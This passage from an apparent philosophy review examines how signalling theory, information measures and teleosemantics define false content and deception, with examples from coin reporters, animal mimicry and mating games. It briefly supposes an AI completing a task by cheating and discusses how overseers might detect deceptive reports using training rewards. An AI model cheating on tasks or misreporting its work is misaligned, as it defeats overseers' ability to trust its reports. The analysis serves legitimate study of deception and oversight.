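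Bullinaria and Levy tested the vectors on 80 multiple-choice questions from an English exam for foreign students. One question asks which of "appropriately", "uniquely", "tremendously" or "decidedly" is closest in meaning to "enormously". The program chose the word whose vector pointed in the most similar direction, and got 85.0% of the questions right. Applicants to American universities from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%. An earlier method, latent semantic analysis, had scored 64.4% using a much smaller collection of text. Bullinaria and Levy's method scored 72.5% with the same collection.

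In a 2012 follow-up, Bullinaria and Levy used about two billion words and reduced the influence of the dimensions along which the vectors varied most. This brought the score to around 97.5%. Some settings reached 100%, but Bullinaria and Levy warned that this was a misleading measure of the method's real performance because they had tried so many settings.

Isaac takes the 2007 results as practical support for Skyrms's vector. But the best scores came from a version in which Bullinaria and Levy replaced every negative entry with zero. With the negative entries left in, the vectors did worse on the synonym questions than any other kind they tried. Isaac reasonably blames limited data, since two rare words may never appear together just by chance, which produces a large negative number. Even so, the negative entries count against a state of the world, so the version that scored best can't rule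 out any state.

The tests also have little to do with truth. In another test, the vectors succeed if "white" is closer to "black" than randomly chosen words are. A measure that puts opposites close together is not much use for telling a claim from its denial. If someone replaced every word in the text and the questions with a code number, the program would give the same answers. Isaac accepts that these vectors capture what words convey about one another, which is different from what they conventionally mean about the world. The experiments show that word statistics contain a great deal about how words are related, but they don't show that those statistics determine what would make a sentence true.

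### Whether such content can be false

Damp, smouldering grass sometimes gives off smoke without any fire. On Isaac's view, this smoke is not in error, because its content is only that fire has become more probable, which is true. Likewise, a mistaken "heads" from the reporter who is usually right conveys that heads has a probability of 0.9, which is correct for reports of that kind.

Isaac suggests that real error might arise when the statistics change. Shannon's theory assumes that a source is *ergodic*, meaning roughly that its probabilities are stable and can be learned from a long enough record. Suppose the reporter who is wrong 10% of the time starts being wrong 90% of the time. The old record still gives "heads" the vector ⟨+0.85, −2.32⟩, but when the reporter says "heads", tails is now nine times as likely as heads. Isaac presents this as a conjecture and leaves the full analysis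 to future work.

The conjecture works for a reporter who suddenly turns dishonest, because the statistics of her reports change. But they also change when a reporter's accuracy improves from 90% to 100%, even though all her reports are now true. The statistics don't change for a reporter who has lied from the start, or for one who moves at random between honest and dishonest spells, if the pattern of spells is stable over the long run.

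Birch shows that the problem is worse for what Skyrms calls propositional content, the kind that a sentence has. A signal has propositional content if it rules out at least one state by reducing its probability to zero, and the content is that one of the remaining states obtains. This content could be false only if someone sent the signal in a state that it rules out. But a signal rules out a state only if nobody ever sends it in that state, so false content is impossible. The reports of the reporter who is wrong 10% of the time have no propositional content, because they rule nothing out.

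One could relax the standard and treat a state as ruled out once its probability is below, say, 1%. Birch rejects this for two reasons that come from Dretske. Information would no longer survive repeated copying, and a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying both together. For example, if two independent claims are each 99% likely, the chance that both are true is only about 98%.

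Birch instead proposes that a signal's propositional content is whatever it would convey at the *separating equilibrium* nearest to the population's actual behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal, and evolution or learning does not tend to change how the population behaves.

He illustrates this with the Philip Sidney game, named after an Elizabethan poet who, as he lay dying, is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier. A sender is either needy or healthy and can signal for water. A donor sees the signal but not the sender's condition, and decides whether to give up its own water.

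Suppose water is worth 1 to a needy sender and 0.4 to a healthy one. The sender loses 0.1 by signalling, and the donor loses 0.4 by giving away water. The two are siblings, so each counts the other's gains and losses at half the value of its own. A healthy sender that gets water gains 0.4, minus 0.2 for its sibling's loss. The remaining 0.2 is more than the 0.1 it loses by signalling, so it benefits from cheating and a fully honest system can't last. If half of all senders are needy, the population can settle into a mixture in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones signal half the time, and donors respond to half the signals.

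A third of the signals then come from healthy senders. The signal's vector is +0.42 for needy and −0.58 for healthy, so it rules out neither state, and on Skyrms's account it has no propositional content. If signalling reduced the sender's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.1, healthy senders would no longer benefit from signalling, and there would be an equilibrium in which only needy senders signalled. The signal would then mean that the sender is needy. Birch gives it the same content in the actual population, which makes a third of the signals false. He prefers this to treating false signals as malfunctions, because a sender that cheats may be working as it should.

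Skyrms now accepts that information alone can't explain how a signal could be false. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, point out that if a signal's content were just the information it carries, an animal's false alarm would mean "there is a predator, or I want your food", which would be true. They propose determining content from situations in which the sender and receiver have a common interest. On this view, the words "a genuine Rolex" get their meaning from honest exchanges, even if most people who say them are selling fakes.

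Skyrms and Barrett also describe a case in which Birch's account seems to give the wrong answer. Suppose there are three states and three signals. Senders use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and receivers nearly always respond to it as if it meant state 1. For state 3, senders use signal 3 in 99% of cases and signal 2 in the rest. The smallest change that would give each state its own signal is to start using signal 2 for state 2. So on Birch's account, signal 2 means state 2, even though nobody has ever sent it in that state. Skyrms and Barrett say it means state 3.

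In one simulation, a sender and receiver learned an alarm call by trial and error. The sender then had safe opportunities to lie in a quarter of the rounds. It usually learned to give false alarms, which worked about 90% of the time, and the call generally kept its meaning. When opportunities to lie were much more common, the lies eventually destroyed the call's meaning.

Both proposals allow for false signals, but they need more than the probabilities of signals and states to determine content. Birch's requires information about the benefits and drawbacks of signalling, and Skyrms and Barrett's requires knowing when the parties' interests coincide. Both also judge a signal false by comparing it with a wider practice. A lone reporter who always says "heads" for tails and "tails" for heads has a good system with one word for each state, and everything he says is true by that system's standards.

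### Mistakes, lies and the choice of states

Even if we set aside falsehood, the honestly mistaken reporter and the occasional liar have the same vector over the two sides of the coin, because they have the same joint distribution of coin and report. Adding the reporter's beliefs to the list of states helps distinguish the two. The table gives the vector, in bits, for the report "heads".

| Reporter | Coin is heads | Coin is tails | Believes heads | Believes tails |
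|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs 10% of the time, always honest | +0.85 | −2.32 | +1 | −∞ |
| Well informed, lies 10% of the time | +0.85 | −2.32 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Well informed and honest, but a faulty line reverses 10% of reports | +0.85 | −2.32 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Well informed, always honest | +1 | −∞ | +1 | −∞ |
| Well informed, always lies | −∞ | +1 | −∞ | +1 |

If both reporters speak the same language, the longer vector distinguishes the one who always lies from the one who is always honest, which mutual information could not do. It still can't distinguish the occasional liar from the faulty line, and someone still has to work out which of the reporter's internal states is the belief that the coin landed heads.

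Someone also has to decide what counts as a separate state. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, Birch can say that the call means "leopard" and that these uses are false. If large cats are a single state, the same calls are true. Birch calls this the partition problem and says he has no solution, though he notes that any theory of content based on information faces some version of it. He suggests that two states might count as the same if they always have the same payoffs. But in nature payoffs depend on very fine differences, so few populations would come close to having a signal for each state.

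An overseer could make the list as detailed as she liked, but a more detailed list would require more data, and she might still leave out the distinction that mattered. If her list for an AI's reports had only "task completed" and "task not completed", she couldn't use it to tell that the AI had completed the task by cheating.

### Bringing in the code

Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, defends Shannon's theory in a different way. He thinks philosophers have misread Shannon's remark that "these semantic aspects" are irrelevant to engineering. Shannon was talking about the messages people want to send, such as English sentences, not the signals that carry them. Warren Weaver, who introduced the 1949 book edition of Shannon's work, misquoted the phrase as "the semantic aspects". Dretske repeated the misquotation and applied the remark to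 signals.

Mann argues that the signals do have content. If an engineer encodes heads as 1 and tails as 0, the signal 101 represents heads, tails, heads. Shannon wrote that the dots and dashes of Morse code represent letters. His theorem about the shortest possible code gives the number of digits needed to describe what a source produces, and it would make little sense if the digits didn't stand for anything. If the encoder jams and sends a 1 when the coin lands tails, the 1 still represents heads, so the signal is false.

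Mann grants that mutual information cannot distinguish signals from cues. Bees find their way using both the waggle dances of other bees and the position of the sun. Only the dance evolved to guide them, but mutual information measures both correlations in the same way. However, Shannon's theorem about noisy channels concerns a sender who can choose a code that protects the message from noise, so it applies to signals and not to cues. Mann concludes that philosophers have confused one of information theory's measures with the whole theory.

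Mann's argument is convincing as a reading of Shannon, but it gives Isaac little support. Mann says that content comes from the code, not from correlations, and he explains the code's role by the function that the sender and receiver were designed to perform together. He therefore supports teleosemantics, the view that content depends on what something was selected or designed to do. Nobody wrote a code for the internal states of a language model, so researchers can't look it up the way engineers can look up a code they chose.

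In *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, Chenguang Lu builds the code into the measure itself. He gives each message a *truth function*, which specifies how true the message is of each state, from 0 to 1. For "adult", it might be 1 for everyone aged 18 or over and 0 for everyone younger. Lu's G measure then scores a message y about a state x as log₂ [T(y|x)/T(y)], where T(y|x) is the truth function's value for that state and T(y) is its average over all states, weighted by their probabilities.

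For the coin, suppose "heads" is completely true of heads and, to allow for occasional mistakes, one-ninth true of tails. The average is 5/9, so a true report scores +0.85 bits and a false one −2.32, the same as in Skyrms's vector for the reporter who is wrong 10% of the time. Under the same truth functions, a reporter who is wrong 90% of the time scores −2.0 bits on average, although his reports share 0.531 bits of mutual information with the coin. The negative score shows that someone who took his reports at face value would be misled.

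People can write the truth function by hand, as legislators do when they define "adult", or fit it to a sample of how speakers use the word. If the sample came from the reporter who is wrong 90% of the time, the truth function would be reversed, and his false reports would score +0.85. So someone has to choose a sample in which speakers mostly use the word correctly. Even with the right truth function, the score measures only how false the reports are. A reporter would get the same −2.0 bits whether he was lying or repeating a friend's lie that he believed.

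## The case for adding interests: deception in signalling games

A liar and a friend who believes and repeats the lie say the same false thing, but usually only the liar gains by it. Many biologists who study animal signals define deception by this kind of gain, because fireflies and butterflies probably have no intentions to examine. Philosophers have tried to make this definition exact by adding gains and losses to Shannon's probabilities.

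### Lewis's game and Skyrms's definition

The usual model comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) describes a sender who sees the state of the world but can only produce signals, and a receiver who can act but sees only the signals. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff. Lewis assumed that both players prefer the same acts, and showed that rational players could then maintain a convention about which signal goes with which state. Skyrms later showed that evolution can produce such conventions without rational players, so the model applies even to bacteria.

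If the players' interests are completely opposed, signalling breaks down because the receiver would use any informative signal against the sender, who would do better to send uninformative ones. Deception becomes possible when their interests partly agree, because the receiver then has some reason to act on the signals.

Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls the signal deceptive if senders systematically use it to misinform, and doing so benefits them and harms the receiver. He measures benefit and harm by comparing each player's payoff with what that player would have received if the receiver had known the true state.

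His main example is a game with three states and three acts. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an invented species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where to mate. Each cell of the table gives the female's payoff first, then the male's.

| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
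|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The three types are equally common. Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females have another. A male who receives the shared signal should assign probability 1/2 to terrestrial, 1/2 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. The beach is then worth 8 to him, and dry land or water only 5 on average, so he chooses the beach. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

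Skyrms counts the shared signal as deceptive. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although she isn't. She gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if the male had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms claimed to refute Immanuel Kant's view that universal deception is impossible, using a modified game in which every signal is deceptive in this way.

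### Withholding and misleading

Godfrey-Smith thinks the shared signal is true. It means the female is terrestrial or amphibious, which is less than she knows, but "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, similarly argues that Skyrms's signals only leave the receiver less well informed than he could have been. Kant wouldn't have called that deception, though Fallis notes that the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan used the word broadly enough to include it.

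Fallis and Lewis make the point with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is empty, so you have become more confident of something false. Skyrms's definition therefore implies that you have been misled, even though you have plainly learned something. The male's probabilities changed in exactly the same way when he received the shared signal.

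The definition has another odd result. Suppose state 1 is true, and one piece of evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). A second piece moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The first step raises the probability of state 2 and the second raises that of state 3, so each counts as misleading. Yet together the two steps raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

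To avoid this, Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate. Inaccuracy can be measured in several ways, including the logarithmic rule, which uses the surprisal of the true state, and the Brier rule, which adds up the squared differences between each state's probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others). When an amphibious female sends the shared signal, the logarithmic score falls from 1.58 to 1 and the Brier score from 0.67 to 0.5. Lower scores mean less inaccuracy, so the male has not been misled by either measure.

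Fallis and Lewis then change the females' behaviour. Terrestrial females now send one signal 7/9 of the time and a second signal 2/9 of the time, while amphibious females do the reverse. Aquatic females always send a third signal. It is as if some terrestrial and amphibious females claimed to be the other type. A male who receives the first signal, "I am terrestrial", should assign a probability of 7/9 to terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. He still goes to the beach, because his expected payoff there is 8, compared with 7.8 on dry land.

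If the female is amphibious, the male's probability for the truth has fallen from 1/3 to 2/9. His inaccuracy has risen from 1.58 to 2.17 on the logarithmic score and from 0.67 to 1.21 on the Brier score, so he has been misled. Fallis and Lewis reach this verdict without relying on any single scoring rule. They first consider the probabilities (2/3, 1/3, 0), which leave the truth at its original 1/3 but assign all the rest to one falsehood. That is not an improvement under any scoring rule yet proposed. The male's actual probabilities are worse still, because they give the truth less.

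### Why deception can carry more information

Fallis and Lewis conclude that only the mixed signals deceive. They don't calculate how much information either arrangement carries, but we can do so from their probabilities. When the two types share a signal, the type of female determines the signal, so the mutual information between type and signal equals the entropy of the signals. One signal occurs 2/3 of the time and the other 1/3, which gives 0.918 bits.

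Under mixed signalling, the three signals are equally common, so their entropy is 1.585 bits. Knowing the female's type leaves 0.764 bits of uncertainty about her signal if she is terrestrial or amphibious and none if she is aquatic, for an average of 0.51 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1.075 bits, so the arrangement that Fallis and Lewis call deceptive transmits more information than the one they call innocent.

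This happens because the mixed signals rule out aquatic females, as the shared signal does, and also give a hint about which of the other two types is present, which is right seven times in nine. The hint makes the male's probabilities more accurate on average, but less accurate when it is false. An overseer who treated low mutual information as a sign of deception would suspect the wrong females.

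### What the sender gains

The mixed signals are less clearly deceptive. An amphibious female gets 10 whether she claims to be terrestrial or admits to being amphibious, since the male takes her to the beach in both cases. Fallis and Lewis point out that the arrangement is an equilibrium and that always revealing her type would earn a female only 4.7 on average. But the shared signal also earns her 10 every time, without misleading anyone. She benefits from keeping the male uncertain, and the false hints add nothing to that benefit, so selection would neither remove nor favour them.

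Fallis and Lewis use a better example to show that Skyrms's comparison with a fully informed receiver is too narrow. The payoffs are different, and females have only two signals for the three types. Terrestrial females send A, aquatic females send B, and amphibious females send A 2/7 of the time and B otherwise. A male who receives A goes to dry land, where an amphibious female gets 5 and he gets nothing. If she had sent B, he would have gone to the place that suits aquatic females, and both would have got 2.

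Signal A misleads the male, because it lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. It also gives her a higher payoff than the other signal, so amphibious females will send A more and more often under the *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution in which behaviour with an above-average payoff becomes more common. Yet both would have got 10 if the male had known her type, so on Skyrms's comparison she loses by misleading him and therefore doesn't deceive him. That seems wrong, because neither of her signals would have revealed her type, and A was the better of the two for her.

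In this game, the information that signals carry about the female's type fell from 0.918 bits to 0.698 when amphibious females began sending A. Misleading signals went with more information in the earlier game, so neither a high nor a low figure is a reliable sign that signals are misleading.

Skyrms's comparison can also count too many signals as deceptive. In another of Fallis and Lewis's games, a female who sends a particular misleading signal gets a payoff of 4, but would have got nothing if the male had known her type, so Skyrms's definition counts the signal as deceptive. But she could have got 12 by sending a signal that gave the male no information. The misleading signal's payoff is below her average of 4.5, so selection would make the signal rarer, and its presence may be an accident. Fallis and Lewis want a definition of deception to exclude accidents. Requiring intention does this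 for humans, and for animals they think the definition must require a benefit that explains why the signal is sent.

They drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, since it rules out white lies and the receiver's loss doesn't explain why the sender misleads him. They don't offer a complete definition of their own, because there is no agreement on how to measure inaccuracy and because a sender might benefit in several ways.

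### Measuring a signal against its ordinary use

Godfrey-Smith suggests a different test. Some uses of a signal help to keep senders and receivers using it. He calls a use deceptive if it would instead undermine the signal by becoming more common. For example, a male vervet monkey sometimes gives a false alarm call to keep a rival from joining the group. If most alarm calls were false, other monkeys would have no reason to respond to them. The shared signal in Skyrms's game has no deceptive use by this test, because terrestrial and amphibious females sustain it equally.

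Fallis and Lewis turn this into an exact test of whether the receiver would have a better response if senders used the signal more often in that state. For the mixed signals, the test picks out the honest use instead of the misleading one. Even if amphibious females claimed to be terrestrial every time, the beach would remain the male's best choice. But if they truthfully said "I am amphibious" more than eight times in nine, he would do better to take them to the water, where they get only 2.

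A defender of Godfrey-Smith could refuse to call the misleading hints deception, since the females gain nothing from them. That objection is harder to make about the game with two signals. Amphibious females could send signal A every time, and males would still have no better response than dry land, because they benefit enough from terrestrial females to outweigh the false signals. Some senders can evidently keep deceiving, however often they do it, provided that enough of the others are honest.

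McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, compares how a sender uses a signal with how the population uses it. Suppose most people say "I love you" only when it is true, and one man says it to everyone. His listeners know how people generally use the words, but not how he does. McWhirter calls this *misuse*, which occurs when receivers who rely on the population's habits give the true state a lower probability, and some false state a higher one, than they would if they knew this sender's habits. Deception is misuse that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. McWhirter's dissertation, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies the definition to begging chicks and to mantis shrimps that bluff in fights, and argues that it allows for universal deception in equilibrium.

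According to Fallis and Lewis, misuse is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. If every female sends the mixed signals in the same proportions, none departs from the population's habits, but males are still misled. Misuse can also occur without deception. Suppose a signal normally moves the probabilities of three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) because senders are careless. One careful sender never uses it in state 3, so from her it would justify (1/2, 1/2, 0). When she sends it in state 1, she misuses it by McWhirter's standard, but the receiver still ends up closer to the truth. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, similarly objects that a sender may depart from common usage only because it has found a way to convey more.

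McWhirter's idea still seems useful for an overseer who has records of many systems, or of one system over a long period, because she can compare a suspicious signal with those records. It can't help her detect a deceptive practice that all the systems share.

### Deception that everyone expects

The hardest case for these definitions is a successful mimic. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. Skyrms considered this an obvious example of deception.

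Zack Davis's blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* adds numbers to an invented version of the story. A patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so males respond to a flash as if a mate were certain, and the first predator to imitate it misleads them completely. But males that allow for predators have an advantage, and once the population has adapted, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Seeing a flash now doubles the probability of a predator, from 1/6 to 1/3. So when a predator flashes, the male's probabilities become more accurate than they were before, yet he still approaches and is sometimes eaten.

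Fallis and Lewis originally accepted the consequence. They wrote that the established mimic is sneaky but doesn't deceive, because her signal only rules out the possibility that the patch of forest is empty. Davis compares their reasoning to that of a business executive who wondered whether a lie is still a lie when everyone knows that executives lie.

Davis thinks these models go wrong by equating a signal's meaning with its effect on the probabilities, which brings back the disjunction problem. On that view, if someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog 80% of the time and at a tree the other 20%, the word means *probably a dog, possibly a tree*, and the speaker is always right. One reader summed up the post as showing that nobody can accept that view of meaning and also define lying sensibly.

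Other readers replied that the listener may be misled even after allowing for liars. In one reader's example, a man is searching for something equally likely to be north, south, east or west of him. Two-thirds of witnesses point the right way, and the rest, who are hostile, point the opposite way. The object is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The man's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But his probability for south rises to 2/3, so he walks south.

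The lie lowers his inaccuracy from 2 to 1.58 under the logarithmic rule, which depends only on the probability he gives the true state, but raises it from 0.75 to 0.89 under the Brier rule. Fallis and Lewis wrote that nothing in their paper depended on which rule was used. This is true of their own examples, but not in general.

Whether a signal counts as misleading can also depend on how one divides up the states, which is Birch's partition problem again. Another reader imagined a population in which 49% of people are good and honest, 49% are evil and honest, and 2% are evil liars. A stranger says that he is good. If the only states are "good" and "evil", the probability that he is good rises from 49% to 96%, so if he is evil, he has misled you. But if "evil liar" is a separate state, its probability rises from 2% to 3.9%, and by the logarithmic rule his lie has brought you closer to the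 truth.

Davis follows Skyrms and Barrett, who take a signal's content from encounters in which both parties have the same interests. The flash then means "I am a *Photinus* female, ready to mate", and it is false when a predator sends it, however often that happens. Davis adds that a lie can't exist without a shared code. Fallis and Lewis (2021) also changed their minds about mimicry, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers an account of content on which the mimic does mislead her victim.

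Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, conclude that no account of deception can be purely informational. They define a deceptive trait as one whose function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. A stick insect's shape deceives in this way without sending any signal, and a person can deceive by telling the truth to someone who expects a lie. Artiga and Paternotte argue that signalling games tend to produce the wrong definitions of deception because the players need not represent anything. Their own definition requires an account of both function and representation, which the games don't supply.

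Birch tries to define deception without false content. On his account, a sender deceives by exploiting the receiver. It gets the receiver to do something that would be beneficial in a different situation, and that the receiver does only because the signal makes that situation more likely. The male firefly approaches because the flash makes a mate more likely, so the definition covers an established mimic. It also allows for deception that helps the receiver. Young pied babblers, which are African birds, associate a purring call with food, and adults sometimes use the call when there is no food to lead them away from a predator.

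Birch's test seems to partly restore Skyrms's verdict on the shared signal. Without a signal, a male would go to the water, where he would get 10 if the female were amphibious. The shared signal sends him to the beach for 8, only because it raises the probability that the female is terrestrial. In this case his payoff falls even though his probabilities become more accurate. A measure of accuracy alone can't detect that loss because it ignores what the receiver needs the information for.

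### Treating payoffs as distortion

In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that philosophers have used too little of Shannon's theory. A signalling game has the same structure as a communication line, with the sender encoding states as signals and the receiver decoding them into acts. Engineers often don't need a perfect copy of a message, so they choose a *distortion measure*, which scores how bad each error is. *Rate-distortion theory* then gives the least information needed to keep the average distortion below a chosen level.

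Martínez turns payoffs into a distortion measure by subtracting each payoff from the highest one available and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. In Skyrms's game, a payoff of 10 is a distortion of 0, a payoff of 8 is 0.2 and a payoff of 0 is 1. In a simpler game with three equally likely states, where both players get 1 for the right act and 0 for anything else, they need 1.58 bits to avoid all distortion. If they don't communicate, they can do no better than guess, and the average distortion is 2/3.

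When interests differ, each player has a separate distortion measure, and one channel has to serve both. No channel in Skyrms's game brings both distortions to zero. The shared signal gives females a distortion of 0 and males 0.133. In another equilibrium, which is best for males, terrestrial females have their own signal and the other two types share one. Males then have a distortion of 0 and females 0.533. Both equilibria carry 0.918 bits between states and acts, and only the payoffs show whom each favours.

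A range of compromises lies between these two, in which one side can gain only if the other loses. At the midpoint, terrestrial females go to dry land 30% of the time and to the beach 70%. Amphibious females go to the water 70% of the time and to the beach 30%, and aquatic females always go to the water. The distortions are 0.267 for females and 0.067 for males. One way to achieve this is for the female to name a place and the male to go there. When an amphibious female says "beach", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.333 to 0.3, and she gets 10 instead of 2. Her signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez shows that it is also misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard.

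Yet a neutral designer might have chosen this arrangement as a fair compromise. Martínez therefore denies that examining single signals can establish manipulation. He adds that receivers have power too, since they can refuse to do what senders want. If the shared signal shows females manipulating males, the equilibrium that is best for males should count as males manipulating females.

This is a good argument against inferring exploitation from deception. It doesn't show that the signals aren't deceptive, since a fair arrangement can contain misleading signals, and Martínez says he isn't disputing Skyrms's definition. The compromise is also unstable, because a terrestrial female who says "dry land" gets 2 but would get 10 by saying "beach", so somebody would have to hold her to the agreement.

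Davis, in *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'*, accepts much of Martínez's analysis but finds its implications uncomfortable. He imagines a public health agency that advises people not to buy masks during a pandemic because it wants to save the masks for doctors. In the model, the agency is only choosing the code that leads to the best acts, and nothing marks its advice as dishonest. Davis wants to distinguish signals designed to reflect the facts relevant to a decision from signals designed to control what other people decide.

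Some of the replies say the missing ingredients are repeated interaction and other people. One reader objected that the agency's strategy looks good only in a single round, because people who discover the truth will stop believing the agency. Another suggested that a proper analysis would need many players, many rounds and the possibility of punishment. A third pointed out that most senders use a code in a way that helps listeners who take it at face value. Deceivers benefit from this, and listeners must accept being misled, trust everyone less or make the effort to find out who is honest. These replies fit the evidence from the games, where the same signal can be harmless or deceptive depending on who else uses it and why.

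### What the games add to Shannon's quantities

All of these definitions use the true state on each occasion, because without it we can't tell whether a signal moved the probabilities in the wrong direction. Most also use payoffs. To exclude accidents or determine what a signal normally means, they also need an equilibrium, a history of selection or learning, or the habits of a population. They are all grade (c) measures, as defined earlier. Rate-distortion theory, which is part of Shannon's work, can take interests into account, but someone has to specify how bad each error is and for whom.

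The additions do help to distinguish an occasional liar from an honest reporter with a faulty line, a problem left unsolved in the coin example. Suppose an overseer starts paying the reporter whenever a listener bets on tails. A faulty line will still reverse heads and tails equally often, but a liar who wants the money will report tails more often than the coin lands tails. If the overseer then pays for bets on heads instead, the liar will report heads too often.

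Such a test can still miss a liar who doesn't care about the money, and it can't by itself separate lying from wishful thinking, in which the reporter's beliefs change along with the payments. Both would count as deception under Skyrms's definition if they misled listeners to the reporter's advantage, but only lying would count under the traditional definition.

Overseers of AI systems can use training rewards as a partial substitute for payoffs. Developers who train a model by rewarding some outputs can record those rewards and check whether false statements became more common where they were rewarded more. This gives them the kind of selection history that Fallis and Lewis look for, but it doesn't tell them what counts as a benefit to the model after training ends.

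## The case that content depends on function and use

A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer secrete any. Teleosemantics explains falsehood as a similar failure to perform a function. On this view, some states have the function of matching a condition in the world. That condition is the state's content, and the state is false when it occurs without the condition.

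According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of teleosemantics think an item's function is whatever earlier items of its type did that led natural selection to keep them. Many also accept functions that come from learning. A table of present-day probabilities doesn't include the history of selection or learning, so teleosemantics needs more than the correlations that Isaac and Skyrms started from.

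### How a state can fail at its job

Dretske defined information so that it could not be false. He later proposed that a representation is a state whose function is to carry a certain piece of information, and that it can fail to do so.

This gives an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose the woman who mistakes cows in the dark for horses works on a farm. She learned to rely on the state because it prompted her to fetch a saddle, which was useful when the animal was a horse. Cows in the dark also triggered the state, but fetching a saddle for a cow never helped her, so cows don't help explain why she kept relying on it. The state therefore means *horse*, even though it shares more information with *horse or cow in the dark*.

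Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, the best-known version, focuses mainly on whoever uses a representation. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby, so the splash means danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the splash needs to have matched danger only often enough to make diving worthwhile. Most splashes could be false alarms and still mean danger.

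One of the coin reporters had two internal variables, U and V, and the probabilities didn't show whether V was a mistaken belief or a planned lie. Her history could also settle that question. V looks like a belief if she developed it because it usually matched the coin and so helped her to act, but like a plan for what to say if she developed it because certain statements earned her money.

In his 2018 book, Nicholas Shea adds that a system with representations must produce some result robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in varied circumstances. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must have stabilised that result. Internal states that correlate with the world, or share its structure as a map does, must help to produce it. Shea also accepts functions that come from design, so his version is easier to apply to machines.

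### A measure of functional content

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) quantify this idea in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. Like Skyrms, they give each signal a vector, but the entries in their *functional content* vector measure how much each state of the world contributes to keeping the signal in use.

The calculation starts with each player's baseline, which is what they would get on average if the receiver ignored all signals and always chose the best single act. A state counts only if both players do better than their baselines when the sender uses the signal in that state. Its entry is the smaller of their two gains, multiplied by the state's probability given the signal. The calculation then scales the entries so they add up to 1.

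In one of their games, males display to females, who decide whether to mate. Both get a payoff of 1 if the female refuses. If she mates, the male gets 2, and she gets 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is not. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 0.25 and a low-quality male's by 0.5.

The population can settle into a pattern in which all high-quality males display and low-quality males account for half of all displays. Females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male that displays has an even chance of gaining 1, so his average gain equals the cost of displaying. A female gets 1 on average whether she accepts or refuses a displaying male. The pattern is therefore an equilibrium.

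The display's informational content is that the male is equally likely to be of high or low quality, which rules out neither. Its functional content is "high quality", because only then do both sides do better than they would without signals. Without signals, females would do best to refuse everyone, and each side would get 1. When a high-quality male displays, the female gets 1.5 on average and he gets a net 1.25. When a low-quality male displays, she gets only 0.5 and he gets 1. Half of all displays are therefore false. Shea and colleagues call a false display deception if the female mates and attempted deception if she refuses.

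They also agree with Godfrey-Smith that the shared signal in Skyrms's game is true, because its functional content is "terrestrial or amphibious". But their measure gives a strange result in another game, where the players have identical payoffs and only two signals for three equally likely states. One signal covers states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response to it earns both players 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Because the baseline is also 4, the signal's content excludes state 2. The signal is therefore false when used in state 2, even though no other arrangement would be better for either player. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the content would become "state 1 or state 2" and the same use would be true, but such a small difference in payoff shouldn't determine whether a signal is false.

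Shea and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their formula and don't claim it is final. They apply it only at an equilibrium that selection maintains, so a signal has no functional content while the players are still changing their habits.

### Getting function from physics

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) object that teleosemantics applies only to things that have undergone selection, which may exclude synthetic organisms. They define *semantic information* without relying on history, as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. Researchers can identify it by removing information and seeing what happens to the system.

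Suppose a bird has hidden food in a forest and remembers where. If we moved many such birds to random forests, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would starve. The birds' information about their environment therefore matters for their survival. A rock's information about its environment does not matter in this way, since moving rocks to different fields would hardly affect how soon they crumbled.

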